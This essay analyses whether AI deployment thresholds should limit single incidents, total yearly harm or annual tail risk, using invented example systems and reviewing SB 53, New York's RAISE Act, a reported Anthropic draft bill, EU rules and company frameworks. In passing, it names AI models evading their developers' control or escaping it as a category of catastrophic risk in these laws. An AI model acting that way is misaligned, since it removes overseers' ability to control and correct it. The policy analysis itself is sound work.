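# Should limits on harm from AI cap single incidents, total harm or both?

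## What is the difference between limiting single incidents and limiting total harm?

A deployment threshold for an AI system is a level of estimated risk above which a company may not release the system or keep it in use. The threshold can limit how often a large accident may happen, how much total harm the system may do in a year, or both. The choice affects which systems pass, because two systems that kill the same number of people on average can differ greatly in how the deaths are spread over time. One may kill people one at a time, every year, while the other may kill nobody for centuries and then thousands in a day.

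Transport deaths show the same contrast. *Catastrophic Risk*, H. Orri Stefánsson's survey of the philosophical questions, compares a funicular railway fire at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in what it gives as the same year. After the fire, the country held two days of national mourning, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. Few would call the road deaths a catastrophe, and Austrians had even seen the steady fall in road deaths as a reason to celebrate.

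Stefánsson dates the train fire to 2010, but it broke out on 11 November 2000, according to hdgö's *2000*, the House of Austrian History's entry on the disaster. The figure of 552 road deaths does come from 2010. Austria had 976 road deaths in 2000, according to a table in the International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021). That is more than six times the number killed in the fire, a sharper contrast than in Stefánsson's comparison.

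Austria's policies followed the same split. Within days of the fire, officials had shut five similar lines until inspectors could check them, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Austria ponders tragedy's lesson* reported. Austria later tightened its fire-safety rules for public transport. For roads, the country tries to reduce total harm. Its strategy for 2021 to 2030 aims to halve deaths and serious injuries, and this target doesn't depend on how many people die in any one crash.

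Comparing 976 deaths with 155 is messy because the totals differ as well as the bunching. In a cleaner example from Stefánsson, exactly one person dies on the roads every day, and every day there is a 1-in-155 chance of a train accident that kills exactly 155 people. Both risks average one death a day. Under a definition that Stefánsson takes from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, the train risk is "more catastrophic" because the expected deaths are equal and its possible toll is larger. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less bunched risk in a pair like this. Defining it this way doesn't settle whether anyone ought to have that preference.

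### Expected harm, individual risk and the three limits

Expected annual harm is the sum of each possible yearly total multiplied by its probability. Insurers calculate this for storms. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) gives an example in which at most one hurricane strikes in a year. A Category 5 storm would cost 15 million and has a yearly probability of 0.003, so it adds 45,000 to the expected annual cost. A Category 2 storm would cost 3 million but is ten times as likely, so it adds 90,000. With the other three categories included, the expected cost is 278,000 a year.

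In 91 years of 100 there is no hurricane and no loss, and in the rest the loss is at least 1 million, so no single year costs the average of 278,000. The average is a sensible starting point for an insurance premium, but it doesn't show whether losses are frequent and small or rare and large.

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a given person. It does not account for how many people bear that risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a fairly safe car with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a death through a technical failure. If the maker sells 1,000 of them, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, or one per century. If it sells 10 million, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, although the risk to each owner is the same. The expected harm from an AI service also grows as it adds users, even if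 each user's risk does not, so a limit on individual risk alone does not cap the total.

Limits on a system as a whole can take three forms. A single-incident limit restricts how often events above a given size may happen, or how large any event may be. A total-harm limit restricts the harm added up over a period, usually measured as expected deaths or losses per year. The less familiar annual-tail limit restricts how likely it is that a year's total harm exceeds a given size, however many incidents contribute to it.

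It is easy to mix up the single-incident limit and the annual-tail limit, since both deal with rare, bad outcomes. Insurers have a separate measure for each, and Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, warn that people often confuse them. One is the chance that the largest event in a year exceeds some size, and the other is the chance that the sum of the year's events does. Homer and Li illustrate the difference with four simulated years:

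- a year with one loss of 100
- a year with no loss
- a year with two losses, of 500 and 300
- another year with one loss of 100

No single event reaches 600, but the total exceeds it in one of the four years, when losses of 500 and 300 add up to 800. Without the loss of 300, the two measures would agree at every size, because they differ only when more than one event can happen in the same year.

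European insurance law already contains a rule with the shape of an annual-tail limit. Article 101 of the Solvency II directive, which the EU's insurance authority reproduces in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets an insurer's required capital at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. Roughly speaking, the insurer must be able to absorb everything except the kind of year that comes once in 200. One huge hurricane and a run of middling storms count alike if they cost the same. (The rule governs how much money an insurer holds, of course, and not how much harm anybody may cause.)

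### Caps and triggers

A number in a safety rule can be either a cap or a trigger. If the estimated risk is above a cap, the activity may not go ahead until somebody has reduced the risk. A company that crosses a trigger only has to meet certain duties, such as testing a system, publishing an assessment or telling a regulator, and can then continue.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use "risk threshold" to mean a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. One of their examples is a single-incident cap from US aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They give a more limited role to compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model and should serve as a first filter to pick out models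 for closer scrutiny.

California's SB 53 (2025), a state law on the developers of the largest AI models, uses a single-incident threshold to trigger duties rather than to cap harm. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident. That definition determines which risks a large developer has to assess and publish about, and helps determine which incidents it has to report. The law doesn't set a probability of such an incident above which the developer must hold a model back.

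The Netherlands has an official risk line for chemical plants and similar sites. According to TU Delft, the authorities may accept a plant that exceeds the line, but they have to justify doing so.

### Three systems with the same expected deaths

The three invented AI systems below show what the limits do. Each has 20 expected deaths a year, and they differ only in how those deaths are grouped into incidents.

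The steady system causes about 20 separate deaths every year. Picture a medical assistant that now and then gives a patient dangerous advice.

The rare-disaster system could be software that runs a large dam. Each year it has a 1-in-500 chance of causing one event that kills 10,000 people, and otherwise it kills nobody.

The faulty-update system also kills nobody in most years. But each year there is a 1-in-100 chance that its developer sends out a bad update that causes 2,000 separate deaths in different places. For example, an update to the medical assistant could introduce a mistake about drug doses that reaches every hospital at once.

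The systems have the same expected deaths, and if each spreads its risk evenly over the same 10 million people, they also have the same individual risk, 2 in a million per year.

The three limits in this example are also invented, and each is treated as a cap. The single-incident limit keeps the probability of an event with more than 50 deaths below 1 in 10,000 in any given year. The total-harm limit allows at most 25 expected deaths a year. The annual-tail limit keeps the probability of more than 1,000 total deaths in any given year below 1 in 10,000.

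| System | Single-incident limit: events above 50 deaths less than once in 10,000 years | Total-harm limit: at most 25 expected deaths a year | Annual-tail limit: yearly totals above 1,000 less than once in 10,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady: about 20 separate deaths every year | Passes | Passes (20) | Passes |
| Rare-disaster: 1-in-500 yearly chance of one event killing 10,000 | Fails (once in 500 years) | Passes (20) | Fails (once in 500 years) |
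| Faulty-update: 1-in-100 yearly chance of 2,000 separate deaths | Passes | Passes (20) | Fails (once in 100 years) |

At any level, the total-harm limit either allows all three systems or stops all three. Lowering it from 25 to 15, for example, would stop all three.

The single-incident limit stops only the rare-disaster system, whose event is 20 times too frequent. The faulty-update system passes, even though its bad years come five times as often and kill 2,000 people, because each death counts as a separate incident and the limit covers only incidents with more than 50 deaths. If a regulator instead counted the update as one incident, the system would exceed the limit by a factor of 100.

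The annual-tail limit avoids that argument because it applies only to the year's total, and it stops both of the bunched systems. But it isn't enough on its own. Only the total-harm limit would stop a much worse steady system that kills about 800 people every year, one at a time. That system would pass the single-incident limit, and it would pass the annual-tail limit because its total would almost never exceed 1,000.

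All three limits also allow very large disasters if they are rare enough. A system with a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of killing 400,000 people has 20 expected deaths a year, but it passes every test in the table because its disaster is rarer than once in 10,000 years. A rule that sets one size and one frequency applies the same frequency limit to every event above that size, however large. Industrial regulators often address this by requiring lower frequencies for larger accidents. They draw this requirement as a criterion line on a graph of accident frequency against deaths, known as an F-N curve.

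### Why a clean record is weak evidence

The probabilities in the table are given, but a real regulator would have to estimate them. The obvious method, counting deaths, works for only some systems.

If the steady system's deaths are independent of each other, the yearly count will fall between 11 and 29 in about 97 years of 100, so even one year's toll gives a fair idea of the average. Road deaths are similar. Austria's fell from 976 in 2000 to 552 in 2010 and 344 in 2020. Lockdowns account for part of the last drop, but the trend is clear from the counts alone. A target of halving road deaths makes sense because the government can check its progress every year.

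The rare-disaster system causes no deaths in 499 years out of 500, so it has a 98% chance of getting through its first ten years without killing anyone. Suppose an inspector starts with even odds on whether a new system is the rare-disaster system or one that never kills anybody. Ten years without a death should lower the inspector's probability that it is the rare-disaster system only from 50% to 49.5%. Ruling out a rate of one disaster in 500 years with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 years without a disaster, and showing with the same confidence that a system meets a limit of one in 10,000 years would take about 30,000.

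The death toll in the year of the disaster is misleading in the other direction. It is 10,000, or 400 times the cap of 25, but the expected toll was 20 all along, so the system never broke the total-harm limit. A regulator who checked actual deaths against the cap would find full compliance, probably for centuries, and then an enormous breach.

Within a week of the Kaprun funicular fire, Edwin Engel, who headed the railway and cable car institute at Vienna's Technical University, told The Christian Science Monitor that long-term accident statistics showed Austrian cable cars to be extremely safe. He may well have been right about the statistics, but the funicular had opened only in 1974, and 26 years of running one line is too short to show whether such a fire comes once in a hundred years or once in a thousand.

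The record is even shorter for AI systems. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past incidents, so risk estimates have to depend on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. For now, they would use risk thresholds to inform decisions about releasing a model, but not to determine them. They also want companies and regulators to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, which can accumulate long before a disaster happens.

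## What do current AI laws and company policies limit?

AI safety rules mostly define the harm they cover by its size, and in the United States that usually means the size of a single event. The table covers the main laws and policies, a bill that California's governor vetoed, and a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic has circulated in the US Congress. None of them specifies how often an event of that size may happen or sets a number for total harm over a year.

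| Rule | Harm that counts | How harms are grouped | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | One incident | Triggers duties to assess, publish and report |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York, from January 2027) | Nearly the same definition | One incident | Triggers similar duties |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | A series of cyberattacks counts together | Would have banned release if the risk was "unreasonable" |
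| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | One incident | A court could block a model if the risk is imminent |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm of certain other kinds | One incident | Triggers a report |
| EU code of practice | No figure | Each company decides | Company may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not specified | Requires safeguards |

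### What SB 53 covers

The State of California built SB 53 around its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute to" more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

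- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The legislature probably meant "arising from a single incident" to apply to both deaths and property damage, which is how the law firm Goodwin (2025) reads it. Grammatically, the phrase could apply only to property damage, which comes just before it. But the list of behaviours is attached to the same phrase, so any 51 deaths would then count, whatever the model had done.

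The law gives no number for "material". A model with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of causing a disaster and one with a 1-in-10,000 chance might both count as catastrophic risks, and their developers would then have the same duties. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a framework for managing such risks and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

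SB 53 does not itself forbid any release, but it requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a company promises in its framework not to release models above some level of risk, that cap is legally binding. The company can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must report some kinds of failure even when they cause far fewer than 50 casualties. They must report any loss of control over a frontier model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), that results in a death or bodily injury. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. These summaries could become a partial count of small harms, covering only those from the kinds of failure the law lists.

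### The three example systems under SB 53

Section 1 compared three invented systems, each expected to cause 20 deaths a year. SB 53's definition covers none of them as described, even if all three run on frontier models.

The steady system, a medical assistant that causes about 20 separate deaths a year, stays far below 50 casualties in any one incident. Bad medical advice isn't on the list of behaviours either, so a higher death toll alone wouldn't make the system meet the definition.

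The rare-disaster system's one event kills 10,000 people, which is large enough to qualify, but the definition also depends on the cause. A malfunction in the dam software may fall outside it, because the software hasn't helped anyone build a weapon or carried out a cyberattack, and an accidental failure wouldn't normally be murder even if a human operator had caused it. The definition would cover a disaster with the same death toll if the software had evaded its operators' control and opened the gates.

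The faulty-update system, whose bad update kills 2,000 people in separate places, exceeds the threshold only if the update counts as one incident. Whether it counts as one doesn't matter for a mistake about drug doses, because that behaviour isn't listed. It would matter if the update had instead caused many copies of the model to evade control and harm people in different hospitals.

So SB 53 is narrower than the single-incident limit in section 1, which covered any event with more than 50 deaths.

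### How the wording became narrower

Earlier bills grouped harms more broadly. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have applied to "critical harms" such as mass casualties from a weapon that a model helped create. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, one version counted harm "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". The version that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 covered a model that conducted "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", or gave precise instructions for one.

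Suppose a model carries out ten linked attacks on power companies, each causing $150 million in damage. Under SB 1047's wording, the damage would be added together to make $1.5 billion, three times the bill's $500 million threshold. Under SB 53, each attack would fall well short of the $1 billion threshold unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. SB 1047 would not have added up unrelated harms, so it would not have covered the steady system either.

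SB 53 at first had similarly broad wording. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version that covered more than 100 deaths or serious injuries from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September 2025, when a California Assembly committee analysed the bill, the number had fallen to 50 and the bill covered only single incidents. This made it stricter about single disasters but more lenient about harm spread across several incidents.

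New York went the same way. Its RAISE Act originally applied to a "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. The text the legislature passed in June 2025 also counted serious injuries and didn't require the harm to come from one incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

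According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended act defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's law, but the match may not be exact. In Wiley's summary, a model that evades control counts in New York only if it does so in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is an odd condition because it uses the term being defined.

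Both states also dropped a ban on releasing models that posed too much risk. California's SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and New York's RAISE Act had a similar clause when the legislature passed it. Both clauses were caps, although neither put a number on "unreasonable". The laws that replaced them mostly require companies to disclose what they know.

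### Reasons for the single-incident wording, and an objection

The legislative findings at the start of SB 53 explain why California wanted "targeted interventions" against catastrophic risks, but not why the harm has to come from a single incident. There are some fairly natural reasons for that requirement, though.

A rule on total harm needs a limit on which harms to add together. Hundreds of millions of people use the largest models, and almost anything used that widely will play some part in more than 50 deaths or injuries over a long enough period. Without such a limit, every large developer would probably always meet a definition with that threshold, and the definition would no longer identify unusual dangers. A total-harm rule can avoid this by fixing a period and a rate, but somebody has to choose the rate.

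It is also easier to trace harm to a model when the harm comes from one event. Investigators can use a cyberattack's logs to work out what the model did. If an AI medical assistant slightly raises the rate of dosing errors at a thousand hospitals, the evidence will be statistical, and it may be impossible to tell which deaths the assistant caused. Still, SB 53 already requires a material contribution from the model, so this difficulty is more a reason to demand good evidence about each harm than a reason not to add the harms up.

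Liability law also lets injured people sue, whether or not 50 others were hurt. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, made this point about the company's draft bill, which has the same threshold. Lawsuits put some pressure on companies to prevent harm, but victims must first learn that an AI system was to blame, and each loss must be large enough to be worth suing over. Both conditions are likely to fail for diffuse harm.

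*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the research institute LawAI, raises the opposing worry. If one model put hundreds of lives at risk, but in unconnected ways and not all at once, the law might not treat the deaths as one incident, and the risk could then fall outside the definition.

SB 53 protects certain staff from retaliation when they report a serious public danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", even if nobody has broken a law. An engineer who reported that a model would kill 300 people in separate incidents, a few at a time, might not have that protection. LawAI notes that the wording also seems to leave out a risk of 49 deaths, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

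The objection seems right about SB 53 itself, which is a law about catastrophes and can reasonably leave diffuse harm to other rules. The gap matters more if people treat the catastrophe threshold as the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, which is roughly what happened in the next dispute.

Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to revise the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't have to consider the definition of catastrophic risk, so the annual review won't necessarily change that definition.

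### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm "arising from a single incident". *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (Kishtwari, 2026) quotes the definition, which is nearly word for word the one in SB 53.

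The draft uses the same words for a different purpose, to help determine when the government may stop a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to be both foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model.

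Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not also require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

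Much of the public criticism was about where the threshold was set. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage weren't a problem. Critics in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accused Anthropic of letting technology firms dictate how many deaths are acceptable.

Cimino replied that the threshold came directly from California law and didn't restrict the government's other tools, but conceded that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company made a firmer promise about the draft's wording that would override state laws.

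Cimino is right about where the number came from, but its origin does little to justify using it in the draft. In California, the threshold helps determine what a company must assess and disclose, and setting it high deprives the public of some information. In the draft, it would also determine whether the government can use this power to stop a model. A number that is tolerable for assessment and disclosure can be much too high for deciding when the government can intervene.

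Mowshowitz describes the threshold as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted it lower, and the industry, which wanted it higher. Mowshowitz thinks the complaints that it is too high were just as valid when California adopted it.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix everything, though. Even if the draft's list of causes included the failures of the three example systems, a threshold of ten deaths wouldn't cover the steady system, just as a threshold of 50 doesn't. That system will kill somebody in the next few weeks, which is imminent, but it kills one person at a time. A threshold of one death would cover it, but would also cover many products that occasionally kill someone and do far more good than harm.

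The rare-disaster system's disaster would easily exceed 50 deaths, but a 1-in-500 chance per year is hard to call imminent. The danger might become imminent only when the dam was about to fail. The faulty-update system would be an imminent danger only briefly, between the company preparing the bad update and the deaths, and even then the government would have to show that the deaths formed one incident. The power would apparently stop none of these systems in an ordinary year.

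The imminence condition is stricter than what Anthropic had suggested a few months earlier. In its Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) recommended SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and set out several options for blocking models. One would let an agency act if a company's own assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. Anthropic included imminence only as a reason for faster, temporary measures. The agency option could have applied to the rare-disaster system if the system's failure fell into one of the covered categories of risk.

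### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold for reporting. An incident or malfunction of an AI system counts as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" even one death. Serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment also counts, as do serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

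This rule still applies to single incidents, and it only triggers a duty to report. But because the threshold is one death, a regulator could use the reports to track how harm adds up. If the steady system ran on a model covered by the duty, and the developer could trace the deaths to it, the regulator would receive about 20 reports a year and could count them. Under SB 53, the same 20 deaths would produce no reports unless they involved one of the listed failures, such as loss of control. A low reporting threshold gives a regulator some of the data that a total-harm limit needs, even though the AI Act sets no such limit.

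The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but they may not always do so, and the scope of the duty is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a repository of code for the Ruby programming language. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

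The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, with a chapter on models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act defines this as a risk of large-scale effects on, for example, public health, safety or society as a whole, whether or not the harm comes from a single event. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models, including by recalling a model.

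According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the safety chapter commit to setting criteria for acceptable systemic risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead. A company must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. This caps risk, which nothing in SB 53 itself does, but each company writes its own criteria.

The code encourages companies to define risk levels by what a model can do, and allows them to add estimates of how likely harm is. A company could therefore adopt a total-harm limit, an annual-tail limit or a numerical limit on single incidents. It could also define its risk levels by capabilities alone, which is much closer to how the companies' own policies work.

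### How AI companies define severe harm

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial figure is at least a hundred times SB 53's. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so on its face it could include thousands of deaths spread over several years.

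The framework narrows this in its criteria for which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or that there would be no feasible way to remedy it. Slow harm can qualify if it can't be reversed. But a steady series of separate accidents, which a company could end by withdrawing the product, seems to fall outside the criterion even if the total reaches thousands.

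Anthropic originally used similar figures. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the devastation it was meant to prevent. Those figures are far above the 50 deaths in the company's draft bill. A company that relied only on the policy's figures could treat an accident that killed 500 people as outside its policy, although it could count as a catastrophe under California law.

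Under these policies, companies test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, and add safeguards when a model reaches a given level. They test for these capabilities because of the number of deaths that could result, but the policies don't require anyone to compare a forecast of deaths with the figures. People can't tell just from a model reaching the level whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 a year or 1 in 10,000.

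Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the language of total harm. In the September 2025 version, some capability levels depend on whether a model could cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". One of these levels covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour. This harm might well build up over many conversations without any single large incident. But the framework sets no number of deaths or amount of damage that counts as severe, and no period over which to add them up.

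## Is one disaster worse than the same number of deaths spread out?

Most of the rules in section 2 apply only to large events. One way to defend them would be to show that a death matters more when many other people die with it. Philosophers and economists have debated this for decades, mostly using examples about aircraft, doctors and coin tosses. The examples are persuasive, but this seems to be mostly because the deaths also harm other people. A regulator can count that harm directly, without giving extra weight to deaths that happen together.

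### How to tell which risk is more catastrophic

Under Keeney's 1980 definition (see section 1), if two risks have equal expected deaths, the one with the larger possible death toll is more catastrophic. In Stefánsson's example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. The definition covers only risks that kill either a fixed number of people or nobody.

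Most real risks have more than two possible outcomes. To cover these, Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define one risk as more catastrophic than another if it is a mean-preserving spread of the other, which means the average number of deaths is the same but probability moves from the middle towards the extremes. Formally, if d and d′ are the numbers of deaths under two risks with the same average, d is more catastrophic when E[f(d)] ≤ E[f(d′)] for every concave function f. A concave f here scores outcomes so that each further death lowers the score by at least as much as the one before.

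The US President and Vice President don't travel together. Suppose each flight has a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing. If the two leaders share a plane, the chance that both die is 1 in 1,000. If they fly separately, the chance that exactly one dies is about 1 in 500, and the chance that both die is one in a million. The expected number of deaths is 0.002 either way, but sharing a plane is more catastrophic. Sharing also gives a better chance that nobody dies, 99.9% compared with 99.8%.

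The definition leaves some pairs of risks unranked. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give an example with three people. The first risk has a 60% chance of killing one person and a 40% chance of killing all three. The second has a 20% chance of killing nobody, a 60% chance of killing two and a 20% chance of killing three. Both average 1.8 deaths. The first is more likely to kill everybody, but the second is more likely to kill at least two people, so neither is more catastrophic under the definition. A regulator who wanted to avoid catastrophes would have to specify more exactly how much worse each extra death makes an outcome.

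Rheinberger and Treich's definition doesn't depend on whether the deaths share a cause, a time or a place. If it covers deaths over a year, the faulty-update system from section 1 is equally catastrophic whether its update kills 2,000 people in separate hospitals or in one explosion. Catastrophe aversion in this sense is therefore a poor argument for a single-incident limit and a better one for an annual-tail limit, which treats the two cases alike.

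### The case for indifference

People who die lose the same thing whether or not others die on the same day. The three example systems in Section 1 also give each person the same chance of dying, so someone who cared only about surviving the year would have no reason to prefer the system with steady deaths to the one with rare disasters.

Standard cost-benefit analysis gives the same answer. It multiplies the expected number of deaths by the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from how much money people would trade for a small change in their own risk of death. Rheinberger and Treich put the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at about $8 million. At that value, deaths from each of the three example systems count as $160 million of harm a year, whether they are bunched together or spread out.

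Some people would probably pay extra to avoid a disaster, because they dread it more or because its probability is so uncertain. An analyst could include that extra willingness to pay, but this would show that people are averse to catastrophes, not that they should be.

### Views that compare individual complaints

Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects. They compare the complaints that individuals could make rather than adding up harm. On many versions of the view, a large number of tiny complaints can't outweigh one serious one.

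Contractualists have to decide when to judge people's complaints about a risky action. On an ex ante view, they judge them before the event and discount each person's possible harm by its probability. Frick (2015) defends a view of this kind in *Contractualism and social risk*.

Mass vaccination is the standard case for the ex ante view. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024), a vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but each child would have a one-in-a-million chance of dying from the vaccine. Vaccination is in every child's interest beforehand, so on the ex ante view nobody has a good complaint. On an ex post view, which considers the harm people actually suffer, about 100 children will die, and their complaints seem much stronger than those of children who would only have been ill. Most people think the vaccination should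 go ahead. Rüger nevertheless argues that contractualists should reject Frick's ex ante view and amend the ex post view instead.

On the ex ante view, it doesn't matter whether deaths are bunched together, since each person has the same complaint about all three example systems. The total doesn't matter either, because adding users at the same individual risk makes nobody's complaint stronger. The view supports a limit on individual risk but gives no direct reason to limit either incidents or totals.

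Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, describes a person who has swallowed poison and can be given one of two antidotes. One is certain to save the person's life but leaves a headache. The other also cures the headache, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. Giving the riskier antidote once seems fine. If a doctor gives it to enough people, though, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die so that the rest can avoid a headache. Many people who would allow the single choice also think that saving a life matters more than curing any number of headaches. Dougherty argues that these two views are inconsistent, but doesn't say which one to give up. An AI model that gives small benefits to huge numbers of people, at a tiny risk to each, raises the same problem.

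Francis objects to the ex ante view more directly, with a case in which a lottery will pick 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to die. A rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Before the draw, each New Yorker has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, so the ex ante view favours saving Ted. Francis thinks this is clearly wrong, and it's hard to disagree. The steady system resembles the lottery, since some deaths are almost certain and only the victims' names are unknown.

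Frick answers that individual complaints are only part of morality, and that people also have reasons to promote wellbeing, which can favour saving the 800. Francis replies that if those other reasons give the right answer in such cases, the complaints may be unnecessary. Frick's answer also leaves open whether 800 deaths at once are worse than 800 spread out, because those other reasons would have to determine that.

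Ex post views can even count against the steady system. Many of them treat every complaint as weak if there is only a small chance that anyone will be harmed. The steady system is almost certain to kill someone this year, while the rare-disaster system probably won't, so these views would treat complaints against the steady system as stronger.

Francis thinks this goes too far in the other direction. In another of Francis's cases, a rescuer can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a 1-in-10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will all die. The usual ex ante and ex post views both favour saving the Texans, although removing the risk to New York would save 800 people on average. Francis would protect New York. This case supports counting small risks of enormous disasters in full, but not giving them extra weight.

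*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the choice between ex post and ex ante views as a dilemma. Ex post complaints make most public policies hard to justify, while a fully ex ante view is hard to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis. The ex ante view and cost-benefit analysis agree at least on bunching.

### Doctors, Presidents and families

The best examples of catastrophe aversion involve people whom others depend on. Stefánsson imagines that Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. In one option, exactly one of them dies, with equal chances for each. In the other, there is a 50% chance that both die and a 50% chance that neither does. Both options have one expected death, but losing both doctors would be a catastrophe for the village. The President and Vice President fly on separate planes for a similar reason,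 since a country can cope with losing one much more easily than losing both at once.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in 1968 that points the other way. A family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft. One aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they each take a different aircraft, one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they all take the same aircraft, there is a one-in-four chance that they all die, and otherwise they all live. Each person's risk is the same either way. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade the family to fly together, and that society should encourage them to.

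It is hard to believe that bunched deaths are both worse and better in themselves than the same number spread out. The examples make more sense if the preferences come from side effects, and we can test that explanation by changing their details.

Suppose one doctor can treat nearly everybody in the village, so losing one doctor leads to one extra death among the patients, while losing both leads to ten. Losing exactly one doctor then means two deaths. The gamble has a 50% chance of 12 deaths (both doctors and ten patients), or six on average. Even someone who doesn't care whether deaths are bunched together would choose to lose one doctor, since the two options have the same expected deaths only if the patients aren't counted.

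If Ann and Bob are instead two villagers whose work others can easily take over, the reason for avoiding the gamble mostly disappears. Similarly, if the passengers in Schelling's example are four strangers, each with a family at home, putting them on one plane no longer prevents any bereavement, so there is little reason to prefer it.

Stefánsson notes that Keeney's definition is plausible only if "fatality" has a very broad meaning, possibly covering all loss of welfare. On that reading, the doctors' options have different expected losses, so preferring one of them is a preference for less harm, not catastrophe aversion.

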